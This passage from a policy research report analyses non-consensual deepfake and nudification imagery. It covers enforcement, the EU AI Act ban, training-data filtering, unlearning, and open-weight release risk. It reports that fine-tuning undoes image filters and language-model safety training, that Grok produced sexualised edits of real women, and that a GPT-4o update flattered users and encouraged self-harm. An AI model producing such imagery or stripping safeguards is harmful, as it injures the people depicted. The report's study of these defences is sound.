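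The closure of Mr. Deepfakes shows that losing a supplier can end a site if the operator can't find another supplier. Nudification sites recover more easily because they don't need an archive of videos or a community of members. Someone who has the model can start again at a new web address.

### Lawsuits, fines and seizures

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of them were offline or no longer reachable from California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. The lawsuit reduced availability, but blocking visitors from one state achieves much less than closing a site.

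In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had advertised nudification apps on its platforms. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudifiers on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September that year. Suing one advertiser was evidently not enough, and Meta could have reduced the problem more directly by checking advertisements before accepting payment.

British enforcement has mostly relied on rules about illegal content and age checks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined 4chan, which disputes Ofcom's authority. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages. Age checks might keep some schoolchildren away, but they don't protect a woman from an adult colleague who uses the site. Website B's administrators promised to introduce age checks while encouraging users to get around them with a VPN.

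American authorities have targeted websites that publish finished images. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, officials made the first seizure under the Take It Down Act in June 2026, taking two domains that had carried hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos. Italian police had alerted the American officials, and French police arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

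Other seizures followed. In September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had seized 12 domains used to sell deepfakes of about 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). In October, the FBI and French authorities seized two sites that carried child abuse material and AI deepfakes, and police arrested a 25-year-old suspected administrator (Johnson, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*, 2026). Later that month, officials seized the domain of a "bulletproof" website that the U.S. Department of Justice linked to intimate images published without consent, among other crimes (*“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, 2026).

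Seizing a domain stops people from using that address, but the operator may still have the files and can register another. The Manhattan prosecutors said they would watch for this. That can be difficult with sites like Website A, whose operators use several copies of the site, change technical suppliers and ignore removal requests. An operator should find it harder to recover from being arrested and losing the proceeds than from losing a domain.

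We don't know where the seized sites' visitors went. These operations also targeted publication, so customers of nudification services could still make images and send them privately.

### Sharing, making and supplying

Lawmakers can punish people who share a fake image, people who make one, or people who supply the tool. The choice largely determines whether a law applies to open-source developers.

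| Target | Example | Position of open-source developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | US Take It Down Act | Not liable for releasing a tool |
| Making | Laws in several US states | Unclear, because the laws don't consistently define a "creator" |
| Supplying | EU ban | Potentially liable, depending on the tool's purpose, its safeguards and how they supply it |

The Take It Down Act covers publishing a fake sexual image of an identifiable adult without their consent, if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026), and platforms must remove reported material within 48 hours. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the Act does not cover tool developers, teachers, or people who request images.

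That gap reasonably protects developers of general face-swap programs from liability for strangers' crimes, but it also protects nudifier operators who don't publish the results. The law can help a victim once an image is online, but it offers little to someone whose classmate keeps a fake on his phone.

A law against making images covers that classmate. Several American states have one, and Medeiros and colleagues say British law also criminalises generating images. Enforcement is hard because police may never learn of an image that its maker doesn't share. Ding and colleagues say some state laws don't make clear who counts as the creator. It could be the person who uploads the photo, the company that runs the app or even the developer of the model. A prosecutor would probably start with the user, but such wording leaves open-source developers unsure whether they could be liable too.

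Bans on supply are meant to prevent nudified images from being made at all. Arkansas has such a ban, Act 827, and in July 2026 The Next Web reported that Britain planned one by the end of the year. The EU's ban is the broadest now in force.

### How the EU ban treats open-source tools

The EU added the ban to its AI Act. It prohibits companies from putting certain AI systems on the European market or into service, and also prohibits using them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems designed to make intimate images without consent, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because they lack "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards".

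A nudifier clearly meets the first condition. Faceswap does not, but it might meet the second, because it has no filter and its misuse is well known. FaceFusion's developers could point to their filter. It therefore matters how much protection "effective" requires from software that runs on someone else's computer.

Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) lists refusal training, content classification and abuse detection among the measures that the rules call for. An open-source developer can implement the first two but can't detect abuse when the software runs on users' own computers. Regulators who insist on monitoring may effectively ban some tools that film-makers use, but if they accept any filter, developers could comply with one that users remove in minutes.

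The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other rules, but not from its list of banned practices. It defines placing a system on the market as supplying it as part of a commercial activity, even for free, so a company that gives away a nudifier would be covered, while a volunteer who posts one on GitHub might not be. The Act also largely excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the ban targets suppliers much more than someone running a program at home.

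It is also unclear whether the ban covers face swaps. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that changing existing material doesn't count as "manipulation" if the change neither exposes more of the body nor alters the sexual activity shown. Read literally, that could include putting a new face on a performer in a pornographic video. A court would probably treat the result as a new image of the victim, since the ban exists to protect her, but regulators should say so explicitly.

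The Next Web also argues that banning an app leaves the underlying model available to the next developer. The first audit of the ban supports this. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that at least two nudification sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. This is some of the first direct evidence that commercial nudifiers run on open weights, though it rests on the sites' own labels. The ban could lead to fines for the operators, but they or their competitors would still have the weights.

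### Was a new law needed?

Before the ban, EU law dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the ban, as saying that many perceived a gap in the law. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, had argued, however, that prosecutors already had enough legal grounds to pursue nudifier providers.

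So many sites survived in the Netherlands and elsewhere either because prosecutors lacked a suitable law or because they had one and didn't use it, and the evidence fits both views. But a ban on the tool itself does simplify cases, because an authority can act without first finding a particular victim.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital-rights network EDRi, accepts that the harm is real but criticises lawmakers for rushing the ban. It also objects that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. A European nudification service could lose its customers in Germany but keep selling in Brazil.

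### The first audit

On the morning the ban began, Mantzarlis and a colleague checked the ten most visited nudification websites. Nine were still accessible in both Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. The sites on the comparable list a year earlier had just over 10 million visits, but the two lists may have differed, so we can't conclude that traffic almost quadrupled.

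The researchers also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites. No site rejected the picture for its content. Eight began to undress her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The main protection was a box or pop-up in which users confirmed that they had consent.

This test shows that the sites will undress a person without any evidence of consent, but it can't prove that they broke the law, since the woman did not exist. Their operators could claim that a hidden check recognises real people. That seems very unlikely, but a regulator would have to rule it out. Mantzarlis suggests letting investigators see how the sites process photos, or legally test the sites with photos that real people have donated for the purpose.

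The audit is a useful starting point but provides almost no evidence of whether the ban works, because no authority could have investigated and fined a company by the first morning. The European Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Bot Mutiny relays reports that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not yet appointed an authority to enforce the ban.

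Enforcement will be difficult even after that. Eight of the ten sites are run from outside the EU. The Act applies to suppliers wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026), and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the threat of a large fine would do little to deter anonymous operators whom officials can't find.

The Commission may have more success with the companies that send customers to these sites. On the first day, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudifiers through app stores, search results and social media. These companies have offices and assets in Europe, so they can't ignore a regulator as easily as an anonymous website can.

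October's traffic could serve as a baseline. If visits from the EU fall over the next six months while visits from elsewhere do not, the ban has probably made a difference. Researchers would also need to check whether VPN use has risen, since VPNs can make European visitors appear to come from other countries. They would also need to check whether EU traffic has merely moved from the original ten sites to others, as happened after Reddit closed r/deepfakes.

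## Which choices before release changed how image and video models were misused?

Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users built far fewer sexual models from version 2 than from the generations before and after it. But they built few models of any kind from version 2, and people who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1. The filter made one model less useful for abuse without clearly reducing abuse overall. Companies that keep their models closed can control how they are used for longer, if they choose to.

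### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion version 1 in August 2022. It had trained the model on images from LAION-5B, which included a substantial amount of pornography, and it reported no tests of whether people could use the model to make non-consensual intimate imagery.

For version 2.0, released that November, the developers filtered the training images with a classifier that scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the limit as 0.1 and calls it "conservative". A limit that low also removes many pictures that the classifier scored as probably safe. The next generation, SDXL (2023), apparently went back to unfiltered data, although Stability AI said it had filtered out "unsafe" imagery.

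Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for models that users had built from each generation and compared how many were tagged as sexual with how many were not. The counts of other models below are calculated from the ratios they report.

| Generation | Training data | Sexual models | Other models (approximate) | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Lightly filtered | 37,075 | 75,700 | 49 |
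| Version 2 | Filtered for adult content | 186 | 930 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently unfiltered | 19,015 | 27,600 | 69 |

Version 1 had 199 times as many sexual models as version 2, but it also had about 81 times as many other models. At version 1's ratio of sexual to other models, version 2 would have had about 456 sexual models alongside its 930 others. It had 186, which is 59% fewer. That is a large difference, but much smaller than the 99.5% drop in the raw count.

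Kamachee and colleagues also searched Civitai for sexual images and found at least 179,345 from version 1 and 128 from version 2. This comparison has the same weakness, because a model with few users produces few images of every kind.

The 59% could understate the filter's effect. If people abandoned version 2 because it lacked sexual content, the filter also caused some of the fall in other models. The figure could also overstate the effect if something else about version 2 put off people who wanted sexual images in particular.

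### Why users rejected version 2

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a new text encoder as well as changes to the data. The text encoder is the part of the model that converts a written prompt into numbers that guide the picture. LAION, the group behind the dataset, made the new encoder, which replaced one from OpenAI. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, as saying that OpenAI's training data "had loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not. Users found that prompts naming a popular game artist no longer produced his style.

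The Decoder describes the two changes separately, but users encountered both at once. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 had made it harder to produce either celebrities or sexual content. The encoder change alone would have made it hard to create a sexual picture of an actress by typing her name, even if Stability AI had left all the pornography in the data. The change matters less for private individuals, because neither version could draw them without fine-tuning.

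Version 2.0 was also worse at drawing people in general. Within weeks, Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The company said version 2.0 was better at buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. That alone could have lowered the share of sexual models, because a model that draws people badly is poorly suited to pornography but may still be good for landscapes.

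Stability AI responded with version 2.1, which it trained further with the limit raised from 0.1 to 0.98, so that the filter removed only pictures the classifier was almost certain about. The standard-resolution model had about 1.4 million rounds of training under the strict filter and 220,000 more under the loose one. Kamachee and colleagues counted both models as "version 2", although their filters differed. Counting them separately would help show whether the strict filter or the new encoder discouraged sexual use. If it was the filter, version 2.1 should have more sexual models for every 100 others than version 2.0 does. If it was the encoder, which both versions use, the ratios should be similar.

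A change of architecture is a weaker explanation, because SDXL also had a new design, yet users adopted it widely and built a higher ratio of sexual to other models from it than from version 1. The return of sexual models with SDXL is the best evidence that the training data mattered, but this assumes that Stability AI filtered SDXL's data less strictly. SDXL may also have attracted these users because it drew people better.

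Users' explanations for version 2's failure point to both the filter and the encoder. Kamachee and colleagues quote one Reddit user who said people had abandoned version 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content", and another who complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists. These are a few selected posts, but they suggest that the filter contributed to the failure, though how much is still unknown.

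### Did version 2 reduce misuse?

Someone who wanted to make a fake nude in late 2022 could use Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of version 2. Runway had released 1.5 the month before version 2 came out, and it was still in heavy use years later. In terms of the displacement formula, nearly everyone the new filter affected had another model available, often one already on their computer.

The filter could prevent only the additional misuse that a better, unfiltered model would have brought. Version 2.0 could make pictures 768 pixels square by default. If it had also been good at sexual content, people making NCII would have had a better tool in November 2022. Instead, many of them probably waited until SDXL came out the following summer. A delay of about eight months would have done the people depicted some good, but nobody has measured whether it led to fewer or less convincing images in that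 period.

Misuse didn't fall overall. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the firm ActiveFence that the number of online discussion threads about creating NCII of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Filtering one generation therefore hadn't solved the problem, though the increase might have been larger if version 2 had been unfiltered.

So version 2 mostly went unused. The filter would have had a better chance of working in August 2022, when users had no equally capable open-weight model to use instead. But they would also have had a stronger reason to restore the missing content. The Decoder reports that Mostaque told critics they could do this by fine-tuning the model. One group, Unstable Diffusion, was already planning to raise money for models without restrictions. The 186 sexual models built from version 2 suggest that some users did add what Stability AI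 had removed, though most apparently didn't think it worth the trouble.

### Wan and other video models

By 2025, the same questions applied to video. Kamachee and colleagues identified ten families of open-weight video models with more than 10,000 Hugging Face downloads in the previous month. They counted how often each family appeared in three general and three sexual Reddit forums, among the models on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models, and among the videos on Civitai. The table covers the four families that they describe as disproportionately used for sexual content. It shows each family's share of sexual results, followed in brackets by its share of other results.

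| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (11%) | 6% (3%) | 1% (6%) |

Only Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had a larger share of the sexual results than of the other results in every column. The description fits LTX-Video poorly because it was rare in the sexual forums and among the sexual videos. Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos, but also for 91% of the other videos. Its overrepresentation in the sexual results on Reddit and among the models is better evidence that it appealed particularly to people making sexual content, though not necessarily NCII.

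Wan's popularity is surprising because Alibaba said it had filtered the model's training data using "computed NSFW scores". The company gave no further details and did not answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues, who conclude that the filter was not a strong safeguard. The details matter because a developer could truthfully describe data as filtered at a limit of either 0.1 or 0.98, the limits used for the two versions of Stable Diffusion 2.

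Alibaba may also have filtered strictly, and users may have added sexual content afterwards. Civitai hosts thousands of adapters that make video models better at producing it. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the original Wan without adapters. If it already produces explicit video, the filter failed during training; otherwise, the filter worked but fine-tuning overcame it.

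The other developers were no more forthcoming. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports of all ten families for any mention of five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Developers who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4 of 10, none in as much as a paragraph |
| Fine-tuning, unlearning or protection against tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Testing for sexual capabilities | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
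| A ban on NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 |

The developers of LTX-Video and SeedVR2 mentioned none of the five. Some developers may have taken precautions they did not describe, or described them only in other languages, which the researchers would have missed because they read only English reports. When the researchers wrote to all ten, only CogVideoX's developers replied, saying briefly that they had done some filtering and testing.

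Licence terms were the most common precaution and among the weakest. Stable Video Diffusion was the model family mentioned most in the sexual forums, even though its licence covers non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) at some length. Cosmos hardly appeared in those forums, and its developers were the only ones to discuss in any detail the safeguards added after training. But they designed Cosmos for "physical AI", meaning AI for machines such as robots, so it might not have interested people making pornography anyway.

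None of the ten reported testing a model after someone had fine-tuned it for sexual content, although people often misuse open weights this way. None described a staged release either. A developer could first offer a model only as an online service, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only after seeing what people tried to do. This approach costs money and requires staff to watch for abuse, so it suits Alibaba better than a university laboratory.

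### Why filtered abilities return

An image model can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. If developers remove abusive images but keep adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, the model may still be able to produce child abuse material. This was Mostaque's reason for filtering version 2. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," he wrote, and Stability AI chose to remove the sexual content.

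In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the other option, removing pictures of children from the training data. They used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse material. The study is also some of the best evidence on how filters fail in general.

The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in pictures. The best method found 94% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of those without. At those rates, a developer filtering billions of images would discard a great deal of useful material and still miss millions of pictures of children.

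They then trained small models with the same design as Stable Diffusion 1, using filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, and asked people to judge the results. To measure difficulty, they estimated how many pictures a user would have to generate to have a 95% chance of getting at least one child with glasses. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

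**1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ**

The filtered models took at most 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per attempt. The filter lowered the rate, but this is a minor obstacle because each picture takes seconds to make. The filter had more effect on the apparent age of the children, who looked roughly six to eight years older than those from unfiltered models.

Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. After 16 minutes of further training on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered model needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered one, though the children in its images still looked about three years older. Teaching the models one child's face worked about equally well with and without the filter. This result is especially relevant to NCII, which depicts a specific person whose likeness the maker supplies. Developers can't protect that person by removing anything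 from the original training data except the sexual content.

Better detection would not solve the problem. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training had ended. The model could not draw the character from any description they tried. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

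Filtering also made models less useful to innocent users. One of the filtered models became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds in its data had included children. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose makers went further, removing all pictures of people, and could not get it to draw a person. But few people would want such a limited image generator.

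Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children offers "no protection to open-weight models". That is fair for people willing and able to fine-tune, but too strong as a prediction of what most users will do, because the study measured what determined people could achieve and not how many would try. Stable Diffusion 2 doesn't settle the matter either, because users had an easier alternative in version 1. The extra effort a filter requires would matter most if every capable model had one and nobody shared a fine-tuned version, but Civitai's thousands of sexual models make the second condition unrealistic.

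### Making a model hard to retrain

Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, which is called unlearning. One common method, Erased Stable Diffusion, adjusts the weights so that a written description of the unwanted subject no longer produces it, but this can leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model made to forget van Gogh's style recovered it within 100 rounds of fine-tuning.

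Another approach, immunisation, is meant to make it harder to teach the model the subject again. IMMA, an earlier immunisation method, simulated the fine-tuning an abuser might attempt and searched for weights from which that fine-tuning would work poorly. It blocked relearning but also made the model worse at learning harmless subjects.

Abdalla and colleagues designed GIFT to avoid that damage by alternating between two kinds of training. On safe pictures, the model trains normally, which preserves its ordinary abilities. On harmful pictures, the method minimises a different quantity:

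**L(immunise) = L(max) + β × L(noise)**

The first term rewards the model for making large errors on harmful pictures. The second pushes its internal responses to those pictures towards random noise, and β sets the weight of the noise. The noise is necessary because a model can produce a poor picture while its inner layers still hold most of the information needed for a good one, so fine-tuning can quickly recover the ability. By a basic result in information theory, the output can't contain more information about the input than the inner layers do, so destroying the information there removes it from the output too.

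In tests, an immunised Stable Diffusion 1.5 model produced noise or failed pictures through 2,500 rounds of fine-tuning on pornography, and it could still learn harmless subjects. When the model was fine-tuned on van Gogh's style, the defence held completely for about 600 rounds. After that, the model began to copy its training pictures, but it could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat.

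It is doubtful whether 2,500 rounds is a serious barrier. The test ended there, so the defence might have lasted longer, but Creţu and colleagues ran twice as many rounds in their 16 minutes of fine-tuning. The sexual-content test also used only 40 pictures, split between training the defence and attacking it, whereas people who build pornographic models can collect thousands. GIFT handles one subject at a time, and Abdalla and colleagues warn that newer fine-tuning methods might defeat it.

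### DALL-E 2

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion, but did not release the weights. Kamachee and colleagues list the controls OpenAI reported. The company filtered sexual images from the training data and hired outside testers to look for weaknesses. It blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked generated images, required users to register with an email address, and suspended accounts for suspicious activity. It kept updating these measures as problems appeared.

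Researchers later found ways to get some sexual content out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of particular people on a large scale. OpenAI's controls probably explain much of the strong contrast with Stable Diffusion. However, they were not tested for long. From August 2022, anyone whose request DALL-E 2 blocked could download Stable Diffusion and easily disable its filter, so abusers had little reason to keep looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's service.

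Some companies that keep their models on their own servers don't add such controls either. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that people were making sexual videos of real women with commercial video services, using one photo and a short description. Most of the videos it found came from mainstream services with millions of dollars in venture capital. Hany Farid, who studies synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that checking finished images was by then "relatively standard" and gave DALL-E as an example, so the companies could have used existing methods.

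### Grok

xAI went further and deliberately allowed its video generator, Grok Imagine, to produce sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues cite a warning from RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, that the generator's "Spicy" setting would lead to sexual abuse. In November 2025, the researchers measured how often the Reddit forums in their study mentioned Grok. It accounted for 12.7% of the mentions in the sexual forums, but its share in the general forums was larger, so it seemed less closely tied to sexual content than Wan was.

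That changed within weeks, when X users began having Grok edit photos of women and girls into sexualised images in late December. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 such images in a single hour on 8 January 2026. This was the peak, so the daily total would have been less than 24 times as high. The number of images made in that hour was still about 40 times the number of sexual models that Civitai's users ever built from Stable Diffusion 2, each of which took time to train.

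Grok was built into X, which helps explain the scale of the misuse. Ding and colleagues note that it posted the images directly in the comments on X. Users did not have to install a program or find or pay for a nudification site, and the victim's photo was often already on X. The result could reach the victim and her followers immediately, whereas someone using Stable Diffusion had to make the picture and then decide to share it. Telegram groups also helped people make these images with Grok, much as Mr. Deepfakes had helped users of DeepFaceLab.

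X restricted the feature after a public backlash. According to an NBC News headline that Kamachee and colleagues cite, X limited "some sexual deepfakes", but Grok would "still make the images". The limits therefore seem to have covered only some uses of Grok. Oh's figure comes from a single hour, so measuring the limits' effect would require a similar count after the change.

Even so, xAI could restrict every user's access on the same day, which Stability AI could not do with version 1. But xAI could also have blocked requests to undress people in photos in December, before it offered the editing feature to X's users.

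## How far do these lessons apply to more capable open-weight models?

Obstacles that stop most would-be misusers can prevent many fake nudes and should also prevent many scams. They offer much weaker protection against a biological attack, where one person's success could kill thousands. This difference matters for large language models because several companies publish the weights of very capable ones. Before releasing such a model in 2025, OpenAI tested the worst that someone could do with it. In December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek set conditions for publishing the weights of its most capable models.

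### How much harm does a release add?

Much of the debate about open release concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it. The steps are to identify the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk without open models, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

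They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They judged it considerable for NCII, because people with no expertise could use fine-tuned models that others had shared. Some of the co-authors worked for GitHub, Hugging Face and Meta, which host or publish open models and benefit from findings of low risk. The NCII finding is more credible because it went against those companies' interests.

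The judgement about security flaws may no longer hold. It dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of nobody who had misused an open model in this way. 程 (2026) writes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the leading models can now find flaws and complete complex network attacks by themselves, and that defenders' testing and approval procedures have not kept up.

Even for NCII, Kapoor and colleagues did not propose withdrawing the image models, because many could run on an iPhone or a MacBook and it was too late to stop them from spreading. They instead recommended acting against models tailored to NCII and against the images themselves. Civitai later took this kind of action by banning models of real people, although users re-hosted thousands of the deleted models.

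They weigh the risks against several benefits of openness. People outside the company that made a model can decide how it should behave, adapt it to new languages and products, study it, and compete with the company. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to anyone else. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best available. These benefits are much larger than DeepFaceLab's, so a restriction that was reasonable for a face-swap tool could be too strict for a language model.

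Judging releases by marginal risk has a weakness, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn each published a model 5% more dangerous than the best one already available, each could truthfully say that it had added little, but the tenth model would be 63% more dangerous than the original baseline. Faceswap's leaders reasoned similarly when they said people would simply use a competitor. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warn of this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow, because users keep fine-tuning the model afterwards.

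### Defenders and staged access

Publishing a tool can help defenders as well as attackers, and Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that the balance differs between fields. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, but they warned AI researchers not to assume the same about their own work. That warning applies to GitHub's comparison of deepfake tools with software exploits when the tools are nudifiers.

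Developers can also release a model in stages, publishing the weights last. In 2023, Irene Solaiman described a range of options between fully closed and fully open release. The same year, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues considered other ways to achieve the goals of open-sourcing. Casper and colleagues point out that if a developer first lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, it would normally leave that stage largely unrestricted to learn what people will do once they have the weights.

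Caution makes sense before the last stage because it can't be undone. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report was downloaded more than three million times a month.

A trial period reveals common misuse better than rare misuse. When AI Forensics put its own image-editing apps on Hugging Face, it collected hundreds of sexual requests within a week, so a short trial of an image model would expose that kind of abuse. A few weeks without an attempt to design a pathogen would reveal very little, because few people would ever try and anyone serious could wait for the weights to be released.

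Staged release is still rare, or at least developers rarely report it. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of 16 prominent families of open-weight models and found no mention of the practice.

### Comparing the two technologies

The cost of running a model gives regulators more leverage over large language models than over face-swap tools. A face-swap program runs on a home computer, while the largest language models need hardware that many users have to rent. Kapoor and colleagues note that a company hosting a model knows which model its customers are using, so it could help the developer watch for misuse. Google used similar leverage when it banned deepfake training on its free computers. But this leverage only works while dangerous abilities require large models, and Wallace and colleagues warn that small models may eventually have those abilities too.

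Few organisations can build a capable language model from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, whereas a lone programmer started a replacement for inswapper_128. One company's decision to withhold a language model therefore has more effect, but the effect doesn't last long because several companies are competing to release the next one. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu gave up its closed strategy and published some of its flagship models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, withholding a model delays public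 access to similar abilities by about that long.

Fine-tuning is cheap in both cases, and it can either unlock an ability the model already has or teach it something new. Unlocking is easy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200, and Casper and colleagues report that people have shared thousands of text models altered in this way. Teaching an image model one person's face is also easy, because a few photos contain everything it needs, but teaching a language model a whole field of science is much harder.

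The two cases differ more in the skill that misuse requires. A customer of a nudification app only has to upload a photo. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would need materials, a laboratory and practical experience as well as information. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people little more help in finding dangerous biological information than the internet did. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, which can do more than retrieve facts.

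Some harms are also easier to defend against than others. Companies can repair software, and they can use a capable model to look for flaws before attackers do. Vaccines and medicines take much longer to develop. Spam filters offer some protection against scam messages, but little can protect someone from a classmate who already has her photo. This makes NCII harder to defend against than some of the harms people fear from language models.

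The last difference is whether the harm comes from many separate acts or from one. The harm from NCII, scams and most harassment is spread over many acts, so preventing some of them always helps. A single biological attack or successful attack on a power grid could do enormous harm.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model to make fake nudes, and safeguards and other friction stop 900 of them. If each person would have made the same number, the harm falls by 90%. That reduction matters even though 100 people could still make them.

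Now suppose that each person instead has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of people who try and *p* is each person's chance of success. The same formula applies to repeated attempts with a filtered image model.

| People who try | Chance that each succeeds | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
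|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping 900 of them lowers the expected number of catastrophes from ten to one. But the chance of at least one falls only from nearly 100% to about 63%, so the reduction is little comfort if even one would be unbearable.

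The last two rows of the table are a reason not to dismiss friction. If each person's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a million, stopping 900 of the 1,000 people reduces the total chance by 90%, the same reduction as for fake nudes. Friction is inadequate only when so many people could succeed that a catastrophe is likely even after most of them give up. People who disagree about friction are therefore partly disagreeing about how dangerous the models already are.

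In the third row, defenders use the time that friction gained them to make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 63% to 9.5%. A delay of a few months helps much more if someone is developing a vaccine or repairing software in the meantime.

These figures assume that everyone is equally dangerous, but friction stops the least skilled people first. Suppose the 900 who give up each had only a 0.01% chance of success, while the 100 who persist each have a 1% chance. Friction would then reduce the chance that at least one person succeeds only from about 67% to 63%. Skill makes less difference with NCII, because a beginner's fake of a classmate can hurt her as much as an expert's.

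If a model is dangerous mainly because it helps beginners, stopping them removes much of the danger its release created, because experts who could cause a catastrophe without the model don't add to its marginal risk. That leaves people who know enough about AI to get around a safeguard but not enough biology to do harm without the model. Beginners can also get around the safeguard once one of these people shares an altered copy, as users of image models have done for years. The best safeguards would therefore keep even an altered copy from being useful for causing harm.

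### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

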